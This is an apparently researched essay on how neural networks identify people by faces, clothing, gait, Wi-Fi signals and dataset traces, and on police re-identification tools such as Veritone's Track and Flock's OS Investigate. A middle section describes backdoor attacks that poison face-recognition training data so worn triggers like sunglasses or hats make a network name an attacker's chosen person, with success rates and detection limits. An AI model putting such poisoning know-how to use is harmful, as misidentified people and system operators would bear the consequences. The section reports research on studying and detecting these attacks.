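But the training labels already defined two tasks, telling people apart and telling kinds of object apart. A body network is trained only to tell people apart, and its labels are the same whether it uses the face or the coat. The result from Dobs and colleagues therefore does not show that part of such a network would specialize in faces.

Selective responses can also extend to things that are not faces. People often see faces in clouds or electrical sockets, an effect called pareidolia. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks and compared them with human judgements and brain recordings. They report human-like pareidolia in networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. Because people also see faces in sockets, a network's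 doing so is weak evidence that it lacks a concept of a face.

### Upside-down faces

People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, and the drop is larger than for most other objects. Psychologists have long treated this inversion effect as a sign that the human brain processes faces in a special way.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found the same effect in networks trained to recognise individual faces. Networks trained to classify objects did not show it, even if they had also learned to detect faces and had trained on as many faces as the face-recognition networks.

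The researchers also trained a network to tell cars apart, and it did worse on upside-down cars. Networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones. So the effect depends on what a network learns to distinguish and on the usual orientation of its training pictures, and is not unique to faces.

In *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2023) used birds to separate these influences further. They took a network trained on 500 kinds of inanimate object and retrained copies of it on 30 kinds of object, 30 bird species, 30 people's faces or 30 individual birds, with the number of pictures matched. They tested each copy on whether two new pictures belonged to the same class, first upright and then inverted.

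The table gives the size of the drop in AUC, measured in standard deviations, when each network handled its own category.

| Category | Inversion effect |
|---|---|
| Individual faces | 7.34 |
| Individual birds | 4.79 |
| Bird species | 2.93 |
| Kinds of object | 1.84 |

The drops for faces and for individual birds did not differ significantly, and both were much larger than the other two. The effect appeared for faces only in the face network and for birds only in the bird network. Yovel and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour with faces and birds can come from separate specialised systems. Thirty birds are a small sample, but the result agrees with the car experiment.

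Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied how many faces networks were trained on. Networks trained on more upright faces showed a larger inversion effect and a larger disadvantage for faces from other groups.

Inversion may matter partly because these networks use the layout of a face as well as its parts. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, altered photographs of faces, for example by moving the eyes further apart or replacing them with someone else's. In two networks trained to identify faces, changing the spacing altered the embedding more than replacing features did. Object classifiers, by contrast, kept most of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues disrupted an object's overall arrangement. Spacing seems to be more useful to a network trained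 to tell faces apart, since nearly all faces have the same parts in the same order.

Turning a face upside down makes it harder for both people and networks to recognise, but it can impair a network much more. According to the conference abstract *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, a standard convolutional network is nearly at chance with inverted faces, while people still recognise some of them. A model whose input was distorted to imitate how the eye's signals reach the brain still recognised half of the familiar faces upside down.

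### The same face with a different sex or race

In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial systems in July and August 2019, from Amazon, Face++, FaceSoft, FaceX, Kairos and Microsoft. They numbered the systems without revealing which was which. On four difficult sets of face pairs, people were right about 70% of the time, while the best system made six errors in 700 trials.

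The researchers then changed the apparent sex or race of faces from a database of 132 women and 170 men. To make a man look female, for instance, they marked 179 points on each face, computed the average male and average female faces, and added the difference between the two in shape and colour to his photograph. This preserved the ways his face differed from the average man's. Each system then compared the altered photograph with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person, using the match threshold its manufacturer recommended.

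The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system declared a match. For comparison, the first column gives this percentage for same-person pairs in one of the ordinary tests, on women with and without heavy make-up.

| System | Ordinary pairs | Men altered to look female | Women altered to look male | Men altered to look Black | Women altered to look Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 43.9 |
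| 2 | 80.2 | 93.5 | 88.6 | 19.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 55.8 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 91.7 | 31.1 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 42.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97 | 31.8 | 18.3 |

System 1, the most accurate overall, had the highest or nearly the highest match rate for every kind of altered face. A low threshold would raise the match rate for both ordinary and altered pairs, which probably explains some of the differences between systems. A low threshold can't explain system 1's results, because that system also correctly rejected at least 95% of the different-person pairs in each ordinary test.

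The alterations were imperfect. The team checked them with the Kairos system, which also classifies sex and race. After the change of sex, it classified all 132 women as male, but it still classified 41 of the 170 men as male. After the change of race, it classified 105 of the women as male, so the last column also involves a change of apparent sex. The systems date from 2019, and newer ones may behave differently.

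A system can encode information about sex but give it little weight when matching faces. Suppose an embedding has 100 numbers, each 0.1 or −0.1, and changing a face's apparent sex reverses the sign of five of them. The similarity between the two embeddings is then 95 × 0.01 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.90. A stranger's embedding that agrees with the original in half its entries has a similarity of 0. With a match threshold of 0.8, the system would reject the stranger but accept the altered face, even though a linear probe could read the apparent sex from those five numbers. If a change of race reversed 20 of the numbers, the similarity would be 0.60 and the system would report no match.

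People treat these differences as much more important. They register sex and race even when the task doesn't require it, and a change in either usually convinces them they are looking at someone else. For a recognition system, identity is whatever stays similar across pictures with the same label and differs between labels. Training rewards the system for ignoring changes in lighting, age, expression and make-up, and Hancock and colleagues suggest that the systems best at this also ignore some changes that people find decisive.

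The systems may not have been wrong, because every altered photograph started as a picture of the right person and kept much of that person's face. The same pairs also tended to be difficult for both the systems and the human participants, with an average correlation of 0.41 for same-person pairs and 0.27 for different-person pairs.

### Does this amount to a concept of a face?

Selective response alone is too weak a test of whether a network has a concept. By that standard, a random network would have concepts of a face and a gazania before any training. Claim (a), that a network starts with no concept of a face, would also be false.

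Use and transfer are less likely to happen by accident. The black boxes show that body networks use the face, but not how much, and the cropped photographs show that what these networks learned also works on strangers in a different kind of picture. Dedicated face recognisers provide further evidence of use. Backdoor triggers placed off the face have failed against some of them, and researchers can measure the influence of each region of the face. If a concept is an ability to pick out and use the same kind of thing in new cases, some trained networks have a concept of a face, and claim (b) is false.

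A stricter definition would also require some understanding of what a face is. A person knows that a face belongs to a head, that it can smile, and that a teapot doesn't have one. A recogniser given only cropped faces never has to learn any of this. DeepFace's classifier would divide its probabilities among 4,030 people even if the picture showed a teapot. The 2023 experiments by Dobs and colleagues also suggest that detecting faces and telling them apart are separate skills for a network, whereas the everyday concept of a face covers both. On this definition, these experiments show only that the networks have a useful set of facial measurements.

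Both definitions are reasonable, but these experiments can refute claim (b) only under the first, and they refute it only for certain networks. Most of the pictures used to train the body networks came from datasets in which people changed clothes, so faces could help identify people when clothing could not. Learning faces would help much less for a network adapted to one day's footage.

A network that can recognise a face may still identify someone by their clothes when the face and clothes belong to different people. Metz and colleagues tested images with the face covered and images of the face alone, but they did not combine one person's face with another's clothes and record which person the network ranked first.

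## Which other signals can identify a person?

A signal can identify a person if it reaches the model, differs between people and stays the same until the next picture. Anna's fingerprints differ from everyone else's and last all her life, but an ordinary street camera can't record them. Her green coat is easy to film, but it identifies her only until she takes it off.

### How many bits it takes

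Bits measure how far a signal narrows a search, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among 50,000, roughly the crowd in a large stadium, takes

log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits

A cue shared by a fraction f of the crowd gives log₂(1/f) bits of information. If clothes and hair come in a thousand equally common combinations, knowing a person's combination gives about 10 bits and narrows a crowd of 50,000 to 50 people. A shirt worn by one person in 10,000 gives 13.3 bits and narrows the crowd to five, but this cue lasts only until they change clothes.

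Bits from different cues add up if the cues are independent. Telling apart the five people in that shirt takes another 2.3 bits, which their heights could supply if all five were different. The 10 bits from clothes and hair can't just be added to the 13.3 from the shirt, because the shirt is part of the outfit.

The figure of 15.6 bits is also a minimum. If each of the other people has a one in 50,000 chance of sharing Anna's mix of features, on average one of them will share it, and the chance that nobody does is only about 37%. For a 95% chance that she is the only match, each person's chance of sharing her mix has to be about one in a million, which corresponds to 20 bits.

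In practice, cues are rarely equally common. If nine people in ten wear black, a black coat gives about 0.15 bits of information, while a red coat worn by one person in a thousand gives about 10. Mistakes reduce these figures, since a system that confuses navy with black gets less information from either color.

### Gait and body shape at long range

A person's gait, or way of walking, can be visible even when the face is too small or turned away. *FarSight* (Liu, Ashbaugh and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that combines face, gait and body shape to recognise people filmed from hundreds of metres away or from drones. In a sample of its footage, the software found a body in 95% of frames and a face in 26%.

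The footage came from BRIAR, a dataset built for a programme of IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. It covers 1,055 people, 411 for training and 644 for testing. FarSight compared outdoor video of the test subjects with pictures and video taken under controlled conditions. It scored similarity separately for each of the three cues and weighted the scores equally. The body-shape part estimated the unclothed body in three dimensions and was designed to separate it from the shape and texture of the clothes.

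In footage where distance, blur or an obstruction made the face hard to use, the right person was among the top 20 results in 32% of face searches, 73% of gait searches and 69% of body-shape searches. Combining all three raised this to 77%, compared with 3% for a random list. But narrowing 644 people to 20 provides only 5 bits of information, and someone still has to pick the right person from the list.

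A practical search must also reject people who are not in the gallery. The threshold was set to give false alarms in 1% of such cases. When faces were hard to use, the combined system missed 91% of the people it should have found. When faces were visible, it missed 68%, while the face score alone missed 57%, so adding the weaker cues made this search worse. Earlier work by Oh and colleagues ran into a similar problem when a long list of body measurements outweighed the face.

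In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the system and weighted each cue according to the quality of the footage. They tested it on 424 people, with 675 others in the gallery as distractors, using a dataset that includes footage taken from up to a kilometre away. The table gives percentages for the difficult footage. The last two columns again use a threshold that allows false alarms in 1% of searches for people outside the gallery.

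| | Top 20, face hard to use | Top 20, face visible | Missed, face hard to use | Missed, face visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 57.1 |
| Gait | 90.6 | 93.2 | 78.3 | 75.9 |
| Body shape | 79.1 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| All three | 91.0 | 95.5 | 69.3 | 44.9 |

On the same test with faces hard to use, the 2023 system put the right person in the top 20 in 62.0% of searches, but that person's score failed to pass the threshold in 91.1%. Gait improved the most. It now puts the right person in the top 20 more often than the face does, even when the face is visible, but it is much worse at scoring that person above the threshold.

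The label "gait" describes what the engineers wanted this part of the system to use. But this part receives cropped video frames and builds on a general-purpose vision network, so it could also respond to hair, shoes or build. People change clothes in the dataset, which makes clothing less useful for identifying them, but the system could still use it. In the 2023 version, the body-shape part worked well when people changed clothes but poorly when they changed their hairstyle, which suggests that it was using hair too.

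In 2023 the face score ranked the right person in the top 20 in 69% of searches at close range and 91% at 400 metres. Liu and colleagues attribute this odd improvement to the cameras used at longer distances, which were more like those that recorded the training footage.

These tests took place outdoors, in wind and air turbulence, but they were organised collections with people who had agreed to take part. The 2025 gallery held an average of about 90 still pictures and 11 videos per person. A police force may have only one photograph of the person it wants, which wouldn't show how they walk. If a crowd of 50,000 people who were not in the gallery walked past, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alarms.

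### Wi-Fi reflections

A body changes the radio waves that pass through or bounce off it. Wi-Fi equipment measures some of these changes to transmit data well, and a neural network can learn to link the measurements to a person. This method uses no camera, so the model has no data on the person's face or the colour of their clothes.

*WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) used Wi-Fi recordings of 14 people walking briefly through a test area between two ordinary routers. Each person was recorded 60 times, wearing a T-shirt, a T-shirt and coat, or a T-shirt, coat and backpack. The receiving router had three antennas and measured signal strength on 114 narrow frequency bands per antenna. The best of three neural network designs ranked the right person first in 95.5% of searches, and the simplest did so in 77.7%.

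Correctly identifying one of 14 people provides only 3.8 bits of information. The 546 training recordings and 294 test recordings work out to exactly 39 and 21 per person, so the network was probably tested on the same people it was trained on. If each person's walks were recorded one after another, small changes in the room or the equipment could also have helped the network identify them.

Avola and colleagues argue that Wi-Fi can detect differences in bones, organs and body composition. Their experiment can't separate these differences from gait or outline, because everyone was walking. *Transformer-Based Person Identification via Wi-Fi CSI Amplitude and Phase Perturbations* (2025) reports identifying people who stayed still, which rules out gait as an explanation, but not outline or posture.

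Measurements this detailed are hard to obtain outside a laboratory because they require modified software that works on only a few network cards. Fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use supported such measurements in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using beamforming feedback, the reports that devices send to help a router aim its signal. Wi-Fi has included this feature since its fifth generation.

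The larger experiment recorded 197 people and reportedly achieved very high accuracy across different walking styles and angles, which Tom's Hardware puts at 99%. Identifying one person among 197 takes 7.6 bits of information, twice as much as in the smaller experiment but about half of what a stadium would require. Neither experiment shows how well a trained system would recognize the same people in another building or several months later.

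A radio recording also doesn't reveal a person's name by itself. Governments already hold photographs of most adults' faces in passport and licence files, but there is no comparable collection of Wi-Fi recordings. To identify someone by name, an observer would first have to record them and learn their name in some other way. Even without a name, the signal could show that the same person had come back.

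The two groups disagree about privacy. Avola and colleagues call Wi-Fi sensing privacy-preserving because it takes no pictures. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2025), where the BFId team works, warns that authoritarian states could use it to watch protesters and calls for safeguards in the next Wi-Fi standard for sensing. KIT's position seems better founded, because a system that recognises people accurately threatens their anonymity even if it doesn't record what they look like.

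### Medical scans and camera traces

Image classifiers can use signals from inside the body when given medical scans. Some networks have matched chest X-rays of the same patient, and others have predicted patients' recorded race from X-rays alone. Recorded race falls far short of identifying a patient. If a quarter of patients belong to a group, knowing the group gives 2 bits of information, which narrows the candidates to that quarter.

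A picture also contains traces of the camera that took it. The light-sensitive cells in a camera's sensor differ slightly from one another, which leaves a faint, fixed pattern in its pictures. This sensor noise can link two pictures to the same camera, but it does not show who is in them. It would help identify Anna only if the camera were usually pointed at her, for example because it was her own phone.

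A camera's make and model are a much weaker clue, since thousands of people may own the same model. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) cites evidence that image networks pick up the camera model and file compression along with the picture's content. If all the training pictures of Anna came from one kind of phone and all those of Ben from another, these traces would predict their names as reliably as their faces would.

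### Naming the dataset

Networks can also recognise which dataset a picture comes from. Torralba and Efros introduced a test of this in 2011, called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on measurements of pictures from 12 well-known datasets, and it identified the source far more often than chance.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger and more varied collections. They trained a network on a million pictures each from YFCC, which consists of Flickr photographs, and from CC and DataComp, which consist of captioned pictures from the web. The network correctly named the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six datasets, it scored 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Twenty human experts averaged 45.4% on the three-dataset version, while a network with only 7,000 weights scored 72.4%.

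Memorising the training pictures could not explain this. When Liu and He randomly divided a single dataset into several imaginary ones, the network could only memorise which pictures belonged to which, and adding pictures made the task harder. With real datasets, adding training pictures made the network more accurate on pictures it had not seen. The features it learned from them also helped somewhat with recognising objects, which Liu and He took as a sign that it had learned something about the pictures' content.

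Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected that the networks were using a simpler cue, the traces left by resizing. The datasets contain pictures of different original sizes, so shrinking or enlarging them all to 224 by 224 pixels leaves slightly different traces. To isolate these traces, they shrank each picture to that size, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the dataset correctly 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for networks trained on the pictures themselves.

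They also gave the ordinary networks computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. The networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, which has many pictures around that width, and 49% to 57% of the 640-pixel textures to CC, where that size is common. So a picture's original size can influence the answer even after all the pictures have been resized to match.

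Size may not be the only cue. When the researchers shrank every picture to 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, which weakens the traces, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. That is still about twice the chance level, though some traces probably survived.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also had a program sort the pictures into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the differences in content are small. But such sorting finds only the most prominent differences. A simple classifier trained on the same network's embeddings with the dataset labels scored 66.9%, so the embeddings contained more information about the source than the groups showed.

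The traces left by resizing could cause problems for person recognition when the training pictures come from different sources. If a company trained a system on passport photographs of some people and video stills of others, the network could use the way each picture had been resized to narrow down the person's name. People looking at the pictures would probably never notice these traces.

### Objects planted as signals

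In all these cases the useful signal was already in the data, but someone who can alter the training data can also add a signal. A model trained on the altered data can learn to link a particular object or pattern, called a backdoor trigger, to a chosen label. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify its users correctly until one of them puts on a particular pair of sunglasses, and then identify that person as someone else.

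Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven ordinary objects with ten volunteers and three networks that had already learned to recognise faces. With the six objects worn on the face, including sunglasses and stickers, networks with a backdoor gave the attacker's chosen name in 81% to 100% of the test pictures. Networks without a backdoor gave that name in about 10%, as expected with ten people.

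Clip-on earrings worked less well, with success rates of 58%, 69% and 85% in the three networks. Wenger and colleagues describe this as a failure, although all three rates are far above 10%. In the network with the 85% rate, earrings did slightly better than a piece of white tape on the face, which reached 81%. But the backdoor had badly damaged that network's normal performance, and it recognised only 63% of ordinary pictures correctly.

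To test whether the earrings themselves were the problem, the researchers edited the pictures to move three of the objects. The earrings succeeded 99% of the time on the face and 69% of the time beside it. Moving the bandana off the face lowered its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses off lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. Heat maps also showed that the network with the earring backdoor responded mainly to facial features.

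This limits claim (c), that a network can use any signal equally well. An earring predicted the altered label equally well whether it was beside the face or on it, but the network learned it more reliably when it was on the face. This is probably because the network had earlier been trained on faces. The researchers retrained only its last two layers, which could use an object only if the earlier layers passed on enough information about it. An earring at the edge of the picture reaches the first layer as clearly as one on the nose, but much of the information about it may be lost before it reaches the retrained layers.

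In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the two earrings were equally predictive but not equally available. A signal's availability depends on the network's training history. A network that first learned to recognise objects might respond to a bag or a hat at least as readily as to a face. In a smaller test, Wenger and colleagues found that a sticker could also act as a trigger in an object-recognition network, with a success rate above 90%.

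Later work shows that objects off the face can also work as triggers in face recognition. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2021) describes 50 networks, each built with a different accessory as its trigger, including hats and bow-ties as well as sunglasses, masks and false moustaches. The triggers worked 99% of the time on average, so the hats and bow-ties are unlikely to have failed. The researchers added the accessories to the pictures by computer and used a different network design, so the results are not directly comparable with those for real earrings. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a face-recognition network will ignore objects outside the face.

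### Detecting a planted trigger

A network with a backdoor is hard to spot because it performs well on ordinary pictures. Wenger and colleagues tried four existing detection methods on their networks, and all did poorly. Some of these methods rely on unusual activity inside the network, but real objects used as triggers produced activity much like that of ordinary pictures.

Raj and colleagues designed a method to find everyday accessories that make a network more likely to give one particular name. It first works out what sort of change to a picture would have this effect, then searches a collection of accessories for those that produce it. An accessory of the right type and colour was among its five best candidates for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a search that tried every accessory in many positions.

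Deciding whether a network has a backdoor proved harder. In a test with ten altered and ten clean networks, the method flagged nearly all the altered ones, but also half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues suggest that it had found unintended backdoors, which are accessories that happened to push a clean network towards one person's name. If they are right, some of these false alarms point to a real weakness, because a stranger wearing a particular hat could be mistaken for that person even if nobody had tampered with the system.

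## How do surveillance systems use signals other than the face?

Several companies sell police software that searches video for a hat, a coat or a heavy build. One such product is Track, from the US company Veritone. According to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Track had 400 customers by May 2025, including universities and state and local police departments. Federal prosecutors began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024.

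Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said Track was meant to help find criminals in situations where "we're not allowed to track people's faces". He added that it also works when a face is hidden or out of view.

### How Track follows a person

Users of Veritone's software can search for people by body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. A company spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the algorithm also uses skin tone to tell people apart, but users can't search by it. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, told StateScoop (2024) that the software relies on attributes such as height and distinguishing marks.

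The underlying method is person re-identification. Veritone bought the technology in 2022 from Vision Semantics, a spin-off from Queen Mary University of London. Veritone's launch announcement that year described a system that picks out "human-like objects" in every video and stores each one as a detection. The investigator selects a person of interest, then reviews the detections that the software returns as most similar.

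The videos can come from street cameras, body cameras, drones, YouTube or members of the public. Veritone says that since an update in October 2024, Track has automatically combined all the footage of a person into a timeline.

A timeline is right only if every link between sightings is right. Suppose six sightings are joined by five links, and each link has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that the whole timeline is right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A careful reviewer can remove some of the errors, but may struggle if the wrong match is another man in the same grey hoodie, filmed from behind, because the footage shows little except the hoodie that misled the software.

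There seems to be no independent accuracy figure for Track, and Veritone doesn't give its own in the launch announcement or on the product page, *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*. The accuracy of academic systems, such as the two that Dominguez-Dager and colleagues tested on unfamiliar office footage, is at best a rough guide to Track's, which may be higher or lower.

It is also unclear whether Track ignores faces. A system with no face-recognition step can still give its network pictures of whole people, faces included, and the body networks that Metz and colleagues studied did use the face. Veritone could prevent this by blurring faces first, but its launch announcement and product page don't mention doing so. Queen Mary University of London says the technology works without facial features "or any other physical characteristics", but the second part can't be true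 of a product that uses body size, hair and skin tone.

In May 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, and Steelberg expected a live version in less than a year. The October 2024 update had advertised "near real-time surveillance" of public gatherings and protests. In March 2026 LeoSight (2026), which makes real-time displays for emergency services, announced that it would build Veritone's object detection into its platform. The announcement doesn't name Track, so it is unclear whether police can now use Track on live video.

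### Flock's searches for people and patterns

Flock Safety is best known for cameras that read car number plates. It has cameras in more than 6,000 US communities and has long told the public that the cameras cannot recognise, identify or track individuals, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*.

Police have nevertheless used some of the cameras to look for people on foot. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes at least hundreds of such searches, in which officers typed a description into a feature called FreeForm. One officer looked for a heavy-set man in a black and white hat. Another looked for someone in an orange vest and construction hat, a description that could fit many people on a building site. Some descriptions included race or signs of political affiliation.

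Even a fairly specific description can return many sightings when a search covers many cameras. Suppose 500 cameras each film 1,000 people in a day, and one person in 2,000 fits the description. A search that made no errors would return 250 sightings, and the officer would still have to work out how many different people they showed.

In August 2026 WIRED reported that Flock had built a more ambitious tool, called OS Investigate. Without access to the working system, the reporters reconstructed its interface from code on Flock's login pages, as Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* explains. The code included the search forms and suggested prompts, but not the model's instructions or any checks on Flock's servers. It is evidence of what Flock designed, but not of how well the tool works or how officers have used it.

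An officer can draw an area on a map and search it for people by physical description alone, according to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*. Other searches are for patterns of movement. One prompt is meant to find possible witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. Another lists vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which could indicate a gang of shoplifters or just people running errands.

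Officers can edit all 69 of the tool's ready-made prompts. Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 search for patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The system leaves out buses, large lorries, trailers and company vans, so the results are mostly private vehicles.

Flock did not dispute these features. A spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said that OS Investigate was separate from the plate-reading product, that the company was developing it with a small group of police partners, and that its capabilities might change before a wider release. The interface also displays a warning about possible mistakes, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*.

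### From following someone to naming them

A surveillance system can follow a person by linking sightings of them, without knowing their name. To name the person, it needs a second dataset that contains names and shares at least one piece of information with the sightings.

Suppose a system follows a woman in a green coat from a station at 17:40, along the high street at 17:52 and into a car park at 18:05, where she gets into a car. The record doesn't include her name, but the last camera shows the car's number plate, which the vehicle register lists under Anna's name and address. Looking up the plate links her name to all three sightings, including the two with no car in them.

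Veritone sells a separate face-recognition product, IDentify, which compares crime-scene footage with an agency's records of known offenders, according to Police Magazine's *My Technology Can…Help You Rapidly Identify Suspects*. An agency with both products could follow someone by their coat until a camera captured their face, then search its records for that face. Oh and colleagues' system did much the same with photo albums.

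Flock's OS Investigate is designed to link vehicle sightings to a second collection of data. WIRED found that it can connect these sightings with police case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs and commercial identity databases, then attach names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate. An earlier 404 Media article, *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*, described internal material that set out a plan to link a plate to a person using data brokers, people-lookup services and data from breaches.

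The search can also start with names. With one OS Investigate prompt, a user can find people arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and request a detailed report on three of them.

Flock says on its website that its plate readers do not identify people by their faces or identify who is inside a vehicle. That can be true even if an officer can get a name by combining the cameras' records with other data. Veritone's promise of tracking without personally identifiable information has the same problem. A timeline may start without a name, but if it begins at the same front door every morning, anyone who can look up the address can probably tell whose it is.

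Joining databases also spreads mistakes. If the system mistook a stranger's green coat for Anna's on the high street, her record now includes the stranger's walk from the station. If she lent her car to a friend, the whole timeline has the wrong name on it. As The Next Web points out, a link between two vehicles doesn't mean their owners know each other.

### A crisp packet and a T-shirt

Two well-known errors show what can happen after a system takes one thing for another. Neither system was trying to recognise a person.

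In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crisp packet as a possible gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal didn't know it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police handcuffed and searched the student, and found no gun.

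In 2021, a traffic camera in Bath, England, read the word "KNITTER" on a pedestrian's T-shirt as the number plate KN19 TER. The owners of the car with that plate, who lived in Surrey, received a fine for driving in a bus lane. The camera's picture showed a woman on foot, but no check stopped the notice from going out. The owners contested the fine and the council cancelled it.

The Bath case is a small example of how linking data can go wrong. The letters the camera misread matched an entry in the vehicle register, which connected the mistake to a person's name and address. If they had matched no entry, the mistake would have been harmless.

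### Hidden faces and missing people

The best argument for searching by clothing and build is that cameras often fail to capture a usable face, as in most of FarSight's long-range footage. If a masked man robs a shop, his clothes, build and direction of travel may be all the police have. Detectives have long searched footage for these details, and Gacek describes Track as a "culling tool" that helps them find the important parts sooner.

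Queen Mary University of London says the technology behind Track helped solve a $32 million theft in the United States and a murder in Australia. The university gives no details of what the software contributed, and it has an interest in the technology's success.

Re-identification may be best suited to finding missing people. Veritone promotes Track for the first 48 hours, when a lost child is probably still wearing the clothes their parents last saw them in, and re-identification works best when people haven't changed clothes. A false match also does less harm than in a criminal case, because an officer who finds the wrong child can usually see the mistake at once.

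Steelberg hopes that Track will also clear innocent people. If a man is arrested because he resembles a suspect, footage might show him across town at the time of the crime. But the footage has to show that it is him, and a matching coat is weak evidence of identity whether it is used to clear him or to accuse him. If Track misses the clip that would clear him, the investigator may never watch it, so the share of true matches it misses matters as much as the number of false ones. Veritone gives neither figure in its launch announcement or on its product page.

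### Searches without a suspect

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that tools such as Track do more than speed up police work. Watching video takes so long that police have had to choose which footage to watch, and this has protected people who were not under suspicion. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU attorney, told MIT Technology Review that Track gives officers a new ability because they can now search video they would previously have ignored.

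Wessler also argues that tracking people by their clothing could be nearly equivalent to face recognition, even though people change their clothes. Someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter looks much the same every day. Most systems would still lose track of someone who changed clothes, but a person with one winter coat may wear it until spring. Whether laws on face recognition cover this kind of tracking depends on how they define biometric data.

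Chad Marlow, also of the ACLU, raised a second objection. He told WIRED that OS Investigate could let officers look for crimes without a specific suspicion, and that telling it to find criminal patterns will produce different results from asking whether there are any. An anonymous serving officer replied that police need every tool available, though he admitted that the search for witnesses made him slightly uncomfortable.

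Officers have already misused simpler tools, such as license-plate readers. The Washington Post found at least 50 law-enforcement officials who had faced accusations or charges of misusing them, and 46 of the cases involved Flock cameras. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 plate-reader incidents, including stalking and wrongful stops. These cases concern cars rather than searches by clothing, but a tool that can find a pedestrian from a description would be at least as useful to a stalker.

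In August 2026 Flock announced that it would cut its default storage period to seven days, lock out users whose activity looked unusual, and require a case code for every search by the end of the year. The shorter storage period could help more than requiring a typed reason for a search. If it covers the data behind OS Investigate and an agency keeps the default, the prompt that looks back over 14 days would have only half its data. Gizmodo reports that OS Investigate asks users for a reason but doesn't seem to require any particular length or detail.

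Gacek's defence of Track is reasonable when a search starts with a crime and footage of the suspect, because a detective would have looked for the same person by hand. It is much less convincing for a list of every car that visited three shops in three days. No detective would have watched all that footage without a crime to investigate, so the software is producing suspects the police would not otherwise have had, rather than saving them time.

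## Do laws on face recognition cover identification by clothing?

Laws on face recognition generally don't cover a search for people wearing a particular jacket, although broader rules on surveillance or personal data may. That can change if the software also uses the person's face or build, and the police may not know whether it does.

An invented case makes the definitions easier to compare. A man in a jacket with an orange and blue zigzag pattern robs a shop, and the police don't know his name. They give a still from the shop's camera to a re-identification network, which processes images of the whole body, and search the past day's recordings from the city's cameras. The network returns the 50 most similar figures, which officers use to trace the man to a railway station.

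In one version of the case, the network responds only to the jacket. In the other, it also uses his face or build, though nobody designed it to. The second version is realistic, because the body networks that Metz and colleagues tested became less accurate when the researchers covered people's faces.

### San Francisco's ban and its wider rule

The United States has no consistent national framework for police use of AI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. More than a dozen states have laws on related technologies such as face recognition, drones and plate readers. MIT Technology Review reported that Montana and Maine sharply limit when police can use face recognition, and that San Francisco and Oakland have near-complete bans.

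The City and County of San Francisco (2019) defined face recognition technology as any process, fully or partly automated, that helps identify a person or confirm their identity "based on an individual's face". With some exceptions, city departments may not obtain or use this technology, or use information from it.

This ban doesn't cover a network that responds only to the jacket, or only to the jacket and the man's build. If the network uses his face, the ban probably applies, because the definition doesn't require anyone to have intended that use. The police could still argue that following an unnamed man isn't "identifying" him, and the ordinance doesn't define that word.

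The exceptions are suited to systems in which face recognition is a separate function. A department may keep a device with built-in face recognition if it didn't acquire the device for that purpose, can't delete the function and doesn't use it. Staff can leave face unlock switched off on a phone, but they can't switch off face recognition in a body network, because the same weights process clothing and faces. Another exception covers information that a department receives by accident and didn't request. An officer who runs a search has requested the result, though perhaps not one based on a face.

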